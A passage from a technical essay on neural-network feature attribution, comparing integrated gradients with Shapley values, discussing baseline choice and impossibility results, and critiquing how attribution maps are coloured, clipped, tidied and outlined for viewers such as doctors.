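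*Proportionality* requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The idea comes from how investors who pool their money share the return in proportion to what each put in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining a network.

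*Symmetric monotonicity* requires that if the output always rises at least as fast with one feature as with another, the first feature gets at least as much attribution per unit of difference from the baseline. This must also hold when the two features belong to different models.

The last row of the table applies only to very smooth functions. It starts from a rule that divides the attribution for functions such as x₁³x₂ in proportion to the exponents, giving three quarters to x₁ and one quarter to x₂. Continuity then extends the rule to other functions by requiring that, as polynomial approximations to a function improve, their attributions approach those of the function itself. Integrated gradients divides x₁³x₂ in this way, but someone who doubted the method would have little reason to accept the rule.

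Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method. They suggest using the further requirements as a guide to when integrated gradients is preferable.

### Integrated gradients or Shapley values?

The main alternative that satisfies the general axioms is the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages each feature's effect on the output over every order of switching features from baseline to input. It can disagree with integrated gradients even on a simple function. Let F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), so that the output rises from 0 to 1.

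On the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so the output rises exactly as x₁ does and doesn't respond to x₂. Integrated gradients therefore gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. With Shapley–Shubik, switching the first feature changes nothing because the other is still 0, so the feature we switch second gets the whole increase. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2.

Both answers are defensible, because the first feature was the bottleneck but the output would have stayed at 0 without the second. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded in 2017 that a preference for either answer seems "somewhat subjective". Symmetry doesn't decide between them, because the two features have different values in the input. The 2017 argument rules out Shapley–Shubik only by requiring a single path, and the main attraction of a single path is that it needs less computation.

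Now raise x₁ from 1 to 4 and leave x₂ at 3:

| Method | Attributions at (1, 3) | Attributions at (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 and 0 | 0 and 3 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

Under integrated gradients, the attribution of x₁ falls from 1 to 0, although x₁ has increased and a larger x₁ never lowers the output. This violates *demand monotonicity*, one of the axioms that *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses to characterise the Shapley–Shubik method. That method violates proportionality instead, so choosing between the two methods means giving up one of these axioms. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), integrated gradients divides the total of 216 in proportion to the inputs, into 180 and 36, whereas Shapley–Shubik gives 170 and 46.

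The minimum also shows that integrated gradients can change abruptly. The method assigns all the attribution to x₁ at the input (1, 1.01), and all of it to x₂ at (1.01, 1). At (1, 1), the whole line runs along the kink, where the gradients don't exist, so the attributions are undefined. Lundstrom and colleagues proved more generally that, in networks with ReLU or maximum steps, a small change to the input can cause a disproportionately large change in the attributions.

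Choosing Shapley values would not end the disagreement. The original *Shapley value* divides a payoff among players who are either present or absent, and it is the only division that satisfies certain axioms. Applying it to a model requires deciding what the model receives when a feature is "absent". The Shapley–Shubik method substitutes the feature's baseline value. SHAP, a widely used family of explanation methods, was defined using the model's average output over cases that share the values of the present features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that such choices produce very different attributions, because each choice defines a different game with its own Shapley value.

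In one of their examples, a model returns y² and ignores x. Nearly all the data have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, but the case to be explained has x = 5 and y = 5. Because no other case has x = 5, knowing x is enough to know y. The averaging approach therefore gives x 11.25, half the difference between this output and the average output. The baseline approach gives x 0. They also trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and the averaging approach gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

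Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. The value of x tells us what the model will output, even though the model doesn't use x. Researchers still use several versions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the averaging approach as standard, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in the absent features. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a uniqueness theorem, but only after fixing a rule that turns each set of present features into a model input.

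Integrated gradients is a kind of Shapley value. If we divide each feature's change into many small steps and treat each step as a player, taking the steps in random order gives a path close to the straight line from the baseline to the input. For smooth functions, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps approaches its integrated gradients attribution as the steps shrink.

### Which baseline?

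Someone who accepts every axiom in one of the repaired arguments still has to choose a baseline. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's change from the baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline always gets zero credit. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird, where the bird's black pixels can't get any credit if the baseline is black.

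Suppose a detector subtracts the bird's brightness from the brightness of the sky behind it. The sky is white (1) and the bird is black (0), so the score is 1.

| Baseline | Score of baseline | Attribution of sky | Attribution of bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three baselines are blank images with a score of exactly zero, so the usual advice to choose a baseline with a score near zero doesn't help choose between them. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues also recommended that the baseline contain no signal, to exclude images such as a photograph of a microscope that someone has imperceptibly altered to bring its "elephant" score to zero. But the three blank images also meet this condition, and so, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, does an image of random noise. They add that a black baseline may give cleaner pictures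 of edges, which is a reason to prefer the picture but has no bearing on whether the scores reflect the model.

Most remedies use more than one baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues describe a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the attributions from a black and a white baseline. They also report that Erion and colleagues proposed averaging over baselines drawn from the training images, arguing that plain black or white images are unlike anything the network has seen. Sturmfels and co-authors investigated baselines made by blurring the image or generating random noise. When we average over several baselines, a version of completeness still holds, in which the attributions add up to the image's score minus the average score of the baselines. But the user has to choose a set of baselines, and each one needs its own run of gradient calculations.

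Sundararajan and Najmi see the choice of baseline partly as an advantage, because it lets the user specify the question. A rejected loan applicant can't become younger but may be able to get a diploma. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets zero attribution, and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to things the applicant could change. This works well when each feature has a clear meaning. It is much harder to say which comparison a doctor has in mind when she looks at a retinal photograph. The map also doesn't show which baseline produced it.

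### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested how storing the same image differently affects attributions. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network with the same weights for images whose values ran from −1 to 0, and adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks gave identical outputs for corresponding images, so Kindermans and colleagues argued that the attributions should be identical too.

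The plain gradient maps were indeed identical. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the darkest value in each version of the data, but failed with a baseline of all zeros. Zero means black in the first version and white in the second, so a developer who enters zeros without checking may get a baseline quite different from the one they intended.

Next, they shifted each pixel by a different amount, so that the shift formed a checkerboard. The checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps with either baseline. In the last experiment, they calculated a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit, while the digit remained visible in the image.

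The choice of baseline explains most of these results, although they look like a serious fault in the method. Affine scale invariance implies that integrated gradients gives the same attributions if we shift the baseline along with the image. The experimenters kept a uniform baseline after adding the checkerboard. In terms of the original images, this is the same as using a reversed checkerboard as the baseline, so the two maps compare the digit with different baselines.

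The experiment is still useful as a warning that a pattern on a map can come from the baseline. Kindermans and colleagues note that a person would spot a cat in the explanation of a digit, but might not notice a similar distortion in an explanation of a sound or language model. Normalising the data to cancel the shift would have protected many of the methods they tested, but they don't regard this as a general solution because other changes to the input could still cause problems.

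### What attributions cannot guarantee

People often read an attribution as a prediction about what would happen if the feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that methods satisfying completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, cannot guarantee that these predictions are correct.

One feature is enough to show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and suppose we want to know how the output responds as the feature varies between 0.9 and 1.1. Here are three models whose output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input:

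| Model | Behaviour between 0.9 and 1.1 | Gradient at the input | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 | Rising | +1 | 1 |
| Climbs to 1.1 at 0.9, then falls | Falling | −1 | 1 |
| Climbs to 1 at 0.9, then stays level | Flat | 0 | 1 |

Completeness makes the attribution 1 for all three models, because the attribution then depends only on the outputs at the two ends. A user who sees the 1 can't tell whether to raise the feature, lower it or leave it alone. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since each of these three models could be the part of a larger model that depends on this feature.

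The theorem covers any two ways the model might behave near the input. Its first main assumption is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest, as a black image normally does. The second is that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bends outside it, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can. Under these assumptions, no test that uses only the attributions can guarantee a better trade-off between correct and false alarms than random guessing.

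This guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including contrived ones. Training might rarely produce such models, so attributions could still work well in practice despite the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on eight datasets, retraining ten networks for each. They checked whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing on either question. On simple tables of data, the plain gradient and two other local methods could do better, but on images all five methods were close to guessing. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, but people who read a map usually look at whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments don't show how often regions would mislead in practice.

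*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on different models fitting the data about equally well, so it concerns how far a ranking can be trusted across models, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues study what attributions reveal about one model.

Their theorem does not rule out every use of attribution methods. The gradient reliably answers questions about very small changes, and most attribution methods work for linear models. Stronger assumptions about the data or the training might also make the complete and linear methods reliable. For other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. For example, a developer can test whether a network relies on a watermark in an X-ray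 by varying the watermark and seeing how the score changes.

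## How should brightness and colour represent attribution scores?

Graphical integrity requires that a pixel with twice the attribution of another look twice as strong, and that positive attributions look different from negative ones. A linear scale is the obvious way to meet the first requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues describe one that gives the largest attribution a value of 255, the maximum for each colour in an ordinary image file, and gives every other pixel a value in proportion. However, people don't perceive brightness in proportion to light, and a strictly proportional map leaves most of the attribution too dark to see. Fixing the second problem, which is more serious, means giving up some proportionality.

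### Twice the light does not look twice as bright

In 1957 the psychologist S. S. Stevens argued that the perceived strength of a stimulus grows as a power of its physical intensity:

perceived strength = k × intensityᵃ,

where k depends on the units and the exponent a depends on what people are judging. For a patch of light in the dark, a is about 0.33. Doubling the light therefore makes the patch look only about 1.26 times as bright, according to Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents Stevens' Power Law*, and it takes about eight times the light to make it look twice as bright. Colour doesn't avoid the problem, because *Brightness Scaling of White and Colored Stimuli* (1960) found that a power law describes coloured lights too.

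It isn't clear which exponent a designer should build into the scale. In the same table, doubling the intensity of a briefly flashed point of light makes it look 1.42 times as bright, and doubling the reflectance of grey paper makes it look 2.29 times as light. *A Power Law for Perceived Contrast in Human Vision* (Gottesman, Rubin and Legge, 1981) reports exponents near 0.7 for the perceived contrast of striped patterns, after allowing for a threshold. None of these experiments resembles an attribution map, where a lesion appears as a small coloured patch among other patches, often on top of a photograph.

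On a standard screen, light output rises roughly as the 2.2 power of the pixel value, so a pixel at half the maximum value gives off about 22% of the maximum light. Under Stevens's law with an exponent of 0.33, that pixel would look about 60% as bright as the brightest one. Mapping scores linearly to pixel values may therefore show their proportions more accurately than Stevens's law alone would suggest, but readers still can't rely on a map for exact ratios.

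Scales that change hue are harder to defend. The popular "jet" scale runs from blue for the least important pixels through green to red for the most important, but red doesn't look like twice as much as green. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) points out that unimportant regions stay visible under this scale and can attract attention involuntarily. *FM-G-CAM* (2023) prefers the "viridis" scale because jet's many colours can be confusing, but this is an opinion and not a test result. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, includes one relevant measurement. In a task involving bone fractures, people were more accurate with ordinary heatmaps than with maps coloured red or blue according to whether a fracture was present. This suggests that meaningful colours don't always help, but it doesn't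 show how to colour positive and negative pixels within one map.

A more basic mistake is to let the photograph affect the brightness of the scores. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues drew some of their maps by multiplying each pixel of the photograph by its attribution. A pixel with an attribution of 10 and a brightness of 0.2 then looks the same as one with an attribution of 2 and a brightness of 1. Payne, Patrick and Fernandez, in *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions*, demonstrated the effect by replacing the attributions with a test pattern. The multiplied map resembled the photograph and lost much of the pattern.

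### What the fireboat map left out

Sundararajan and colleagues drew a linear map of the fireboat photograph, using integrated gradients with a black baseline and showing only positive attributions. It highlighted jets of water on the left, but the jets on the right and the structure of the boat stayed dark. A map of only the 500 pixels with the largest attributions looked much the same, although those pixels held just 7.7% of the total attribution magnitude. A viewer of the linear map could easily conclude that the network had recognised the fireboat from the left-hand jets alone, when most of the attribution was elsewhere.

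The cause is the *long tail* of small attributions, which together make up most of the total. Across 63 images, it took about 150,000 pixels out of a million to account for 80% of the attribution magnitude from integrated gradients, but a linear map showed only about 500. The pattern was similar for guided backpropagation and for the gradient multiplied by the image. A change to the training or to the attribution method might shorten the tail, but the researchers did not pursue that question.

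Suppose we rank the pixels with positive attributions in the fireboat image from largest to smallest, and count down the list until we have 75% of the total. The last pixel we count has about 1/25 of the largest attribution, so a linear scale gives it a brightness of about 10 out of 255, which looks black.

The consequences are worse in medicine. The researchers also drew a linear map for a retinal photograph that specialists had graded as severe diabetic retinopathy. The network had graded it correctly, but the map missed many of the small haemorrhages and bulging blood vessels, especially at the lower right. A feature that helps doctors identify the more severe forms of the disease was only faintly visible. A version with a different brightness scale highlighted these signs, but a doctor who saw only the linear map might think the network had overlooked them.

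### Clipping

The simplest way to brighten the tail is *clipping*, which sets every attribution above a chosen value T to T before drawing. The brightness of a pixel with a positive attribution a is then

brightness = 255 × min(a, T)/T.

If T is the largest attribution, this is the linear scale. For the fireboat, Sundararajan and colleagues set T at the 99th percentile, which clipped only the top 1% of pixels. The brightest pixel had been about 25 times as bright as the pixel that completes 75% of the total, and clipping reduced this ratio to about 5. The dimmer pixel's brightness rose from about 10 to about 50, which is visible against black. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) also recommend the 99th percentile in *SmoothGrad*, a paper on reducing noise in gradient maps, and warn that maps may otherwise be almost entirely black.

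The two ratios imply that T was about a fifth of the largest attribution, so pixels whose attributions differed by up to a factor of five looked equally bright. Sundararajan and colleagues correctly say that this sacrifices graphical integrity for a small fraction of the pixels, but those pixels have the largest attributions, so they hold more than 1% of the total attribution and are probably where the viewer looks first.

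To compare settings, we can define coverage as the share of total attribution that belongs to pixels at or above a visibility threshold. For example, a map might have only ten pixels, with attributions of 50, 10, 8, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, which add up to 100. We assume that viewers can see only pixels with a brightness of at least 40. The table also includes a square-root scale, where brightness is proportional to the square root of the attribution.

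| Attribution | Linear (T = 50) | Clipped at 20 | Clipped at 10 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| 10 | 51 | 128 | 255 | 114 |
| 8 | 41 | 102 | 204 | 102 |
| 6 | 31 | 77 | 153 | 88 |
| 5 (three pixels) | 26 | 64 | 128 | 81 |
| 4 (two pixels) | 20 | 51 | 102 | 72 |
| 3 | 15 | 38 | 77 | 62 |
| Coverage | 68% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The linear scale shows only three pixels. Clipping at 10 shows all ten, but makes the top two equally bright even though one has five times the attribution of the other. Clipping at 20 hides only the weakest pixel and makes the top pixel twice as bright as the second, instead of five times. The square-root scale shows every pixel and preserves their ranking, but distorts every ratio. Clipping preserves the ratios between scores below T, which is a good reason to prefer it when the viewer cares about the weaker features.

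High coverage does not guarantee a good map. If we clipped these attributions at 3, all ten pixels would have maximum brightness and coverage would still be 100%, but we could not see their relative importance. The visibility threshold also depends on the screen and the lighting in the room. Pixels are also only a stand-in for the features that people recognise, such as a jet of water or a lesion. Sundararajan and colleagues would have preferred to measure coverage in those features, but they counted pixels because that was easier to analyse.

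Some displays also have a lower limit, and its effect on graphical integrity depends on how it is applied. Setting attributions below the limit to zero keeps the remaining ones in proportion. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which uses attributions to decide how much of an image to reveal, instead subtracts the lower limit L and divides by the remaining range, so an attribution a between L and the upper limit T has visibility (a − L)/(T − L). With L = 2 and T = 10, attributions of 4 and 8 become 0.25 and 0.75, so the second looks three times as strong as the first although it is only twice as large.

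No clipping percentile is right for every map. A 99th-percentile limit clips the top 1% of pixels even when they are not outliers, and a lower percentile can brighten pixels that the viewer considers irrelevant. In the 2019 user study, eye doctors mostly preferred unclipped maps to ones clipped at the 95th percentile.

### Positive and negative scores

In a colour image, each pixel has three attributions, one each for red, green and blue, and most displays combine them into one number. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) compares several rules for combining them, using maps for a network that detects damaged grains of barley. The choice of rule can change the sign of the result. If a pixel's attributions are −4, +3 and 0, their mean is negative but their maximum is +3, so a map that shows negative values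 in red and positive values in green would colour the pixel red under the first rule and green under the second. Taking the largest magnitude or the root mean square discards the sign. Adding the three attributions is the safest choice for integrated gradients, because the pixels' totals then still add up to the change in the score.

Smilkov and colleagues found that discarding signs made gradient maps of ImageNet photographs look cleaner. They suggest that the sign of a gradient often depends on context. Brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it stand out more, so its gradient would be positive, while a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient, even though the network is responding to a ball in both cases. The sign is more informative in pictures of handwritten digits, where the digit is always white.

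Discarding the sign of an attribution, though, makes evidence for a label look the same as evidence against it. It can also make maps from two very different networks look alike, which matters for a later dispute over whether such maps reflect the model at all.

However, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed two patterns of negative attribution, and only the second is evidence against the label. In the first, negative pixels lie right next to positive ones within the same feature, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on either side of an edge. All the negative pixels in the fireboat map were of this kind. In the second, a whole feature is negative. They would leave out the first kind as redundant to reduce clutter, but they think the second is worth showing.

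However, "redundant" negative attributions can still carry information. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a retinal photograph and found negative attributions inside the lesions and positive ones around the edges. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. A viewer shown only the positive attributions would see the edges but would not learn that the interiors lowered the score relative to a black baseline image.

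The baseline can also produce this pattern. Suppose the detector that subtracts a bird's brightness from the sky's is given a light grey sky (0.8) and a dark grey bird (0.2). The score is 0.6. Against a black baseline, the sky gets +0.8 and the bird −0.2. The detector responds to the bird's darkness, but the bird is red on the map because it is slightly brighter than black. Against a white baseline, the bird gets +0.8 and the sky −0.2. A dark lesion could get a negative attribution in the same way. So red means "lowered the score compared with the baseline", which is not always the same as "evidence against the diagnosis".

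Sundararajan and colleagues recommend showing experts both signs at first, then hiding the negative attributions if they turn out to be mostly redundant. This is reasonable for exploring a model but risky as a permanent setting, because the next image may contain real evidence against the label. Hiding negative attributions can also make the evidence for the label look stronger than it is. For example, if the positive attributions add up to 1.5 and the negative ones to −0.6, the score rose by only 0.9.

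When a map shows both positive and negative attributions, they should share a scale. The 2019 paper applies its linear scale to the two signs separately. If each sign has its own maximum, a strongest negative attribution of −5 will have the same pixel value as a strongest positive attribution of 50. Equal pixel values can also differ in brightness, because full green on a standard screen is more than three times as luminous as full red. Many colour-blind people also find red and green hard to tell apart.

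Payne and colleagues propose brightening a uniform mid-grey for positive attributions and darkening it for negative ones. They do this separately for each colour channel, so the map keeps information that adding up the channels would lose. However, each sign gets only half the brightness range, which makes a long tail even harder to see. They also offer an unsigned version and recommend using both together.

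### When a weak map looks strong

Suppose a network gives one scan a score of 0.9 for a disease, another scan 0.09, and the black baseline zero. Suppose also that every attribution in the second scan is a tenth of the corresponding one in the first. If the display scales each map to its own maximum, the two maps will be identical, and a doctor would see equally bright lesions in both even though the lesions added ten times as much to the first scan's score. Clipping each map at its own 99th percentile has the same effect.

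Tětková and colleagues describe this problem in their barley maps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise notes that maps need a fixed range to be comparable across images. Some displays make the problem worse by setting each map's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. If the scores are −2, 0 and 2, a pixel that contributed nothing gets half the maximum brightness.

Scaling can also hide differences between two labels for the same image. To see which parts of an image a network associates with each of two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", Smilkov and colleagues scaled both gradient maps to the range from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. The result helps show where the maps differ, but if one label's gradients were ten times as large as the other's, it would not show that.

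The most direct remedy is to use the same T for every map. Tětková and colleagues set it at the 99th percentile of all the attributions in a set of images, so that a few outliers cannot determine the scale. But a shared T again conflicts with coverage. If we set T for both scans to 0.03, the attribution of the brightest pixel in the first scan, the brightest pixel in the second gets a value of about 26, and the second map may look completely black. That correctly suggests weak evidence, but it doesn't show a developer where the evidence came from.

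A shared scale has other limits. A doctor who reads one scan at a time has no set of images to compare, so the designer must fix T in advance from a reference set. Attribution methods produce numbers of very different sizes, so a scale that suits one may not suit another. Brightness also shows the attribution at each pixel rather than the total. If two scans both score 0.9, but the attribution is concentrated in a small lesion in one and spread across the whole retina in the other, the second map will look much weaker.

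Sundararajan and colleagues recommend labelling each map with the class and the prediction score, and stating whether colours distinguish positive from negative attributions. With integrated gradients, the label can also state how much of the score comes from a region, because the method satisfies completeness. In a 2017 example, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms in a molecule accounted for 46% of the network's score, while all the other pairs accounted for −3%. A designer could add up the attributions inside a lesion in the same way, if someone outlined it. The label could also give the positive and negative totals and the baseline's score, so that the viewer knows what the attributions should add up to.

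A colour bar shows what score each colour represents, which helps the viewer read individual pixels. If scores above 10 are clipped, the brightest colour should be labelled "10 or more" instead of "10". When maps have separate scales, their colour bars differ only in their numbers, which a busy viewer might not check. A colour bar is therefore more useful alongside a shared scale than as a substitute for one.

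Sundararajan and colleagues also suggest a slider that lets viewers adjust coverage. A doctor could start with the strongest pixels and then reveal weaker ones, which would remove the need for a single compromise setting. But a viewer can also move the slider until the map matches what they already believe.

In one study, people often accepted one picture of an attribution map and rejected another, although both showed the same scores. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed each of 90 people 60 sets of nine pictures. All nine pictures in a set displayed the same scores from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions, but with different limits on what the display showed. One group saw heatmaps, another contour lines and a third plain masks. Participants selected every picture that they thought captured the object in the photograph.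 On average, they accepted 3.6 of the nine when the highlighted region extended beyond the object, and 2.4 when it covered too little of it.

For the heatmaps, the lower limit influenced their judgements most. With contours and masks, people favoured higher limits when the highlighted region was too large, because these trimmed it closer to the object. They were judging the maps as instructed, but the task measured plausibility, not faithfulness. Zhao and colleagues also built a slider for designers, with a bar chart showing the predicted agreement that the map matches the object at each setting. They don't present the highest bar as the best choice, and a designer who treated it that way would be adjusting the map to win approval. A safer slider would start at the same setting for every image and show the coverage at each position, so viewers could see how much of the attribution they were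 hiding.

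## How can the map be made clear without hiding the image?

Clipping makes weak attributions visible, but many of them are scattered specks, so a map with better coverage is often messier. If the map is laid over a photograph, the specks also cover details that the viewer wants to check. Morphological clarity means that highlighted features have clean shapes, which reduces the mess, and layer separation means that the viewer can see the photograph and the attributions separately. The usual techniques for both discard some attributions, so a designer needs to know which ones.

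### Closing gaps and removing specks

Sundararajan and colleagues tidy their maps with two standard operations from image processing. *Closing* fills small holes, and *opening* removes small specks. Both slide a small window over the map and combine two simpler steps:

- *Dilation* switches a pixel on if any pixel in the window around it is on.
- *Erosion* keeps a pixel on only if every pixel in the window around it is on.

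Closing is dilation followed by erosion, and opening is erosion followed by dilation. The table shows closing and then opening applied to a single row of pixels, with a window three pixels wide. A 1 marks a highlighted pixel.

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| Original | 0011011000100 |
| Dilate | 0111111101110 |
| Erode (closing is complete) | 0011111000100 |
| Erode | 0001110000000 |
| Dilate (opening is complete) | 0011111000000 |

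Closing filled the gap between the two marks on the left, and opening removed the lone mark on the right. Removing that mark made the map easier to read if it was noise, but lost a sign of disease if it was a small haemorrhage in a retina. The operations can't be used to distinguish the two, because they respond only to size and shape. If the two marks on the left were separate lesions, closing has made them look like one larger lesion.

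Opening an image with a 3 by 3 pixel window removes everything that cannot contain a whole 3 by 3 block. A line two pixels wide disappears however long it is, so a map could lose an entire fine blood vessel. The effect also depends on the resolution. A lesion four pixels wide survives, but shrinking the image to half its width first would make the lesion two pixels wide, and opening would then remove it.

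The order of the operations matters too. Sundararajan and colleagues list closing first, and *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* (Nain, 2020), a tutorial for the Keras software library, uses the same order. A standard example in the Scientific Python Lectures removes small regions before filling holes. In the row above, that order would leave nothing, because no mark is three pixels wide until closing joins the two on the left.

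Real attributions have different strengths, so software often uses a graded version of the same operations. Dilation then gives each pixel the highest value in its window, and erosion gives it the lowest. Suppose the marks in the row have these strengths:

| Stage | Row | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 6 5 0 4 7 0 0 0 9 0 0 | 31 |
| After closing | 0 0 6 5 5 5 7 0 0 0 9 0 0 | 37 |
| After opening | 0 0 5 5 5 5 5 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 25 |

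Tidying has removed the pixel with the largest attribution, which held 29% of the total. It has also made a pixel with no attribution as bright as any other and erased the differences within the group. So tidying can damage both coverage and graphical integrity. A report of how much of the score a region accounts for should use the sum of the original attributions, because the tidied values no longer satisfy completeness.

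The specks may also be real evidence, if the model relies on a noise-like texture. Sundararajan and colleagues show that tidying makes the maps less cluttered for photographs of a baboon and an African hunting dog. But a hunting dog has a mottled coat, and the tidied map does not show whether the missing specks were noise or part of how the network recognised the animal.

If tidying has its own control, as they suggest, a viewer can switch it off without changing the brightness scale. Nain's code has such a control and leaves tidying off by default. A designer could also display the share of attribution that tidying removes. A loss of 2% is probably harmless unless it includes a small lesion, but a loss of 29% would be a good reason to look at the untidied map. To test whether the specks affect the model's output, a developer can replace them with the colours around them and run the network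 again, though the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Keeping the photograph visible

Viewers want to see the photograph itself, either to verify what the attributions show or to form a fresh opinion. The main ways of combining the photograph with the attributions are:

| Display | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Colour overlay on a grey photograph | Each attribution appears exactly where it belongs | Covers detail and removes the photograph's own colours |
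| Toggle between photograph and map | Each appears in full, in the same position | Never shows both at once, and needs a screen |
| Side by side | Both appear in full at the same time | The viewer has to match positions by eye |
| Mask that darkens low-attribution areas | Draws attention to the highlighted parts | Hides the rest of the photograph |
| Outlines around important regions | Leaves nearly all of the photograph visible in colour | Hides differences in strength within and between regions |

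Sundararajan and colleagues draw most of their maps as overlays. They turn the photograph grey so that its colours don't clash with the green and red of the attributions, but they concede that the viewer can no longer see the photograph clearly. The loss of colour matters in medicine, where a doctor may need to see how red a spot is.

Leaving the photograph in colour can be worse. Nain's code adds as much as 204 to the green value of each pixel and caps the result at 255. A black pixel with the maximum attribution becomes bright green, but a white pixel already has a green value of 255, so it stays white however large its attribution is. For the classifier of wolves and huskies that relied on snow, this overlay could hide the attribution on the snow.

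*visualization.py*, a similar program on GitHub, reduces the problem by dimming the photograph to 70% of its brightness before adding green. A white pixel with the maximum attribution then turns pale green. Captum, an explanation library from Meta, offers an overlay that by default blends the heatmap equally with a grey copy of the photograph. The heatmap is white or nearly white where the attribution is zero, so the overlay halves the photograph's contrast even there.

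Masks are riskier for a doctor who wants a second opinion. If the model missed a lesion, a mask may darken that part of the scan, and the doctor could miss it too. Masks vary in how much they hide. Google Cloud's image explanations include a black mask that hides the unpredictive parts. The default mask in TruLens' *Visualization Methods* first blurs the attributions, which merges nearby specks into regions, then leaves the masked parts of the photograph at an opacity of 0.2. Captum multiplies each pixel of the photograph by its attribution, so a dark pixel stays dark even if it was important.

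Switching between the photograph and the map is the most accurate option on a screen, because both pictures keep all their detail. Sundararajan and colleagues mention switching but propose outlines, which don't need an interactive display.

### How to draw the outlines

The procedure in the 2019 paper has five steps:

1. Give every pixel with a non-zero attribution the value 1 and all others the value 0.
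2. Group the highlighted pixels that touch each other into regions, known as *connected components*.
3. Add up the attributions in each region and rank the regions by their totals.
4. Keep the top N regions.
5. Draw a border around each one.

Integrated gradients gives almost every pixel at least a tiny attribution, so the first step only works if the designer has already set weak attributions to zero. The 2019 paper is inconsistent about this. Attributions below the 30th percentile take the value at that percentile in the caption of a retinal map, but become zero in the description of the user study. Outlines need the zeros because if the weak attributions all took some small positive value, every pixel would count as highlighted and the whole image would form a single region.

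The paper's description of the last step also seems to contain a mistake. It says the border is the difference between a region and its opening. But opening a 5 by 5 pixel square with a 3 by 3 window shrinks the square to 3 by 3 and then restores it to 5 by 5, so there is no difference. For a more ragged region, the difference would be the thin spurs that opening removed, not the border.

Subtracting the *erosion* of the region does give a border. Erosion shrinks the square from 25 pixels to the central 9, so subtracting them leaves a ring of 16 around the edge. Dhamdhere, Mudrakarta and colleagues released a library for drawing maps with the method's code in *Integrated Gradients*. The source file for Nain's tutorial, *integrated gradients*, links to that release as the original implementation. The tutorial uses erosion, as does Captum's function for drawing borders, so "opening" in the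 2019 paper is probably a mistake for "erosion".

The tutorial departs from the paper's procedure in other ways that change which regions a viewer sees. It replaces the attributions with ones and zeros before adding them up, so it ranks regions by area rather than total attribution. Suppose a lesion covers 20 pixels with an attribution of 0.9 each, and a faint patch covers 100 pixels with 0.1 each. The paper's rule ranks the lesion first because its total is larger, 18 against 10, but the tutorial's code ranks the patch first.

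The code also keeps at most three regions. That may be enough for a photograph of one animal, but a diseased retina can have haemorrhages all over it, and most of them would get no outline. A doctor could easily conclude that the model had ignored the ones without outlines.

The code fills holes, including large ones, before it looks for regions, and this can hide how the model treats a lesion. In the 2017 retinal example, the interiors of lesions had negative attributions, so a map of only the positive ones would show each lesion as a ring. After hole-filling, the viewer would see one outline around the whole lesion, as though everything inside it had raised the score.

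Even a correct outline loses much of the graphical integrity of a brightness scale, because a region with a total attribution of 50 gets the same border as one with a total of 5. To show the difference, the designer could vary border thickness or print each region's share of the attribution beside it. Outlines also depend on the threshold, because a few faint pixels can connect two regions that a slightly higher threshold would separate.

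*Extremal Contours* (2025) computes a contour as the explanation itself, so there is no pixel map to tidy afterwards. The method looks for a compact region that supports the prediction and describes its edge with a tenth to a hundredth as many parameters as comparable methods that learn a mask pixel by pixel. The contour is smooth by design, and because the smoothness is part of the explanation and not only its display, a viewer cannot turn it off to look for finer detail. If a model relied on scattered small marks, one smooth contour could not show them separately.

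### What the label should include

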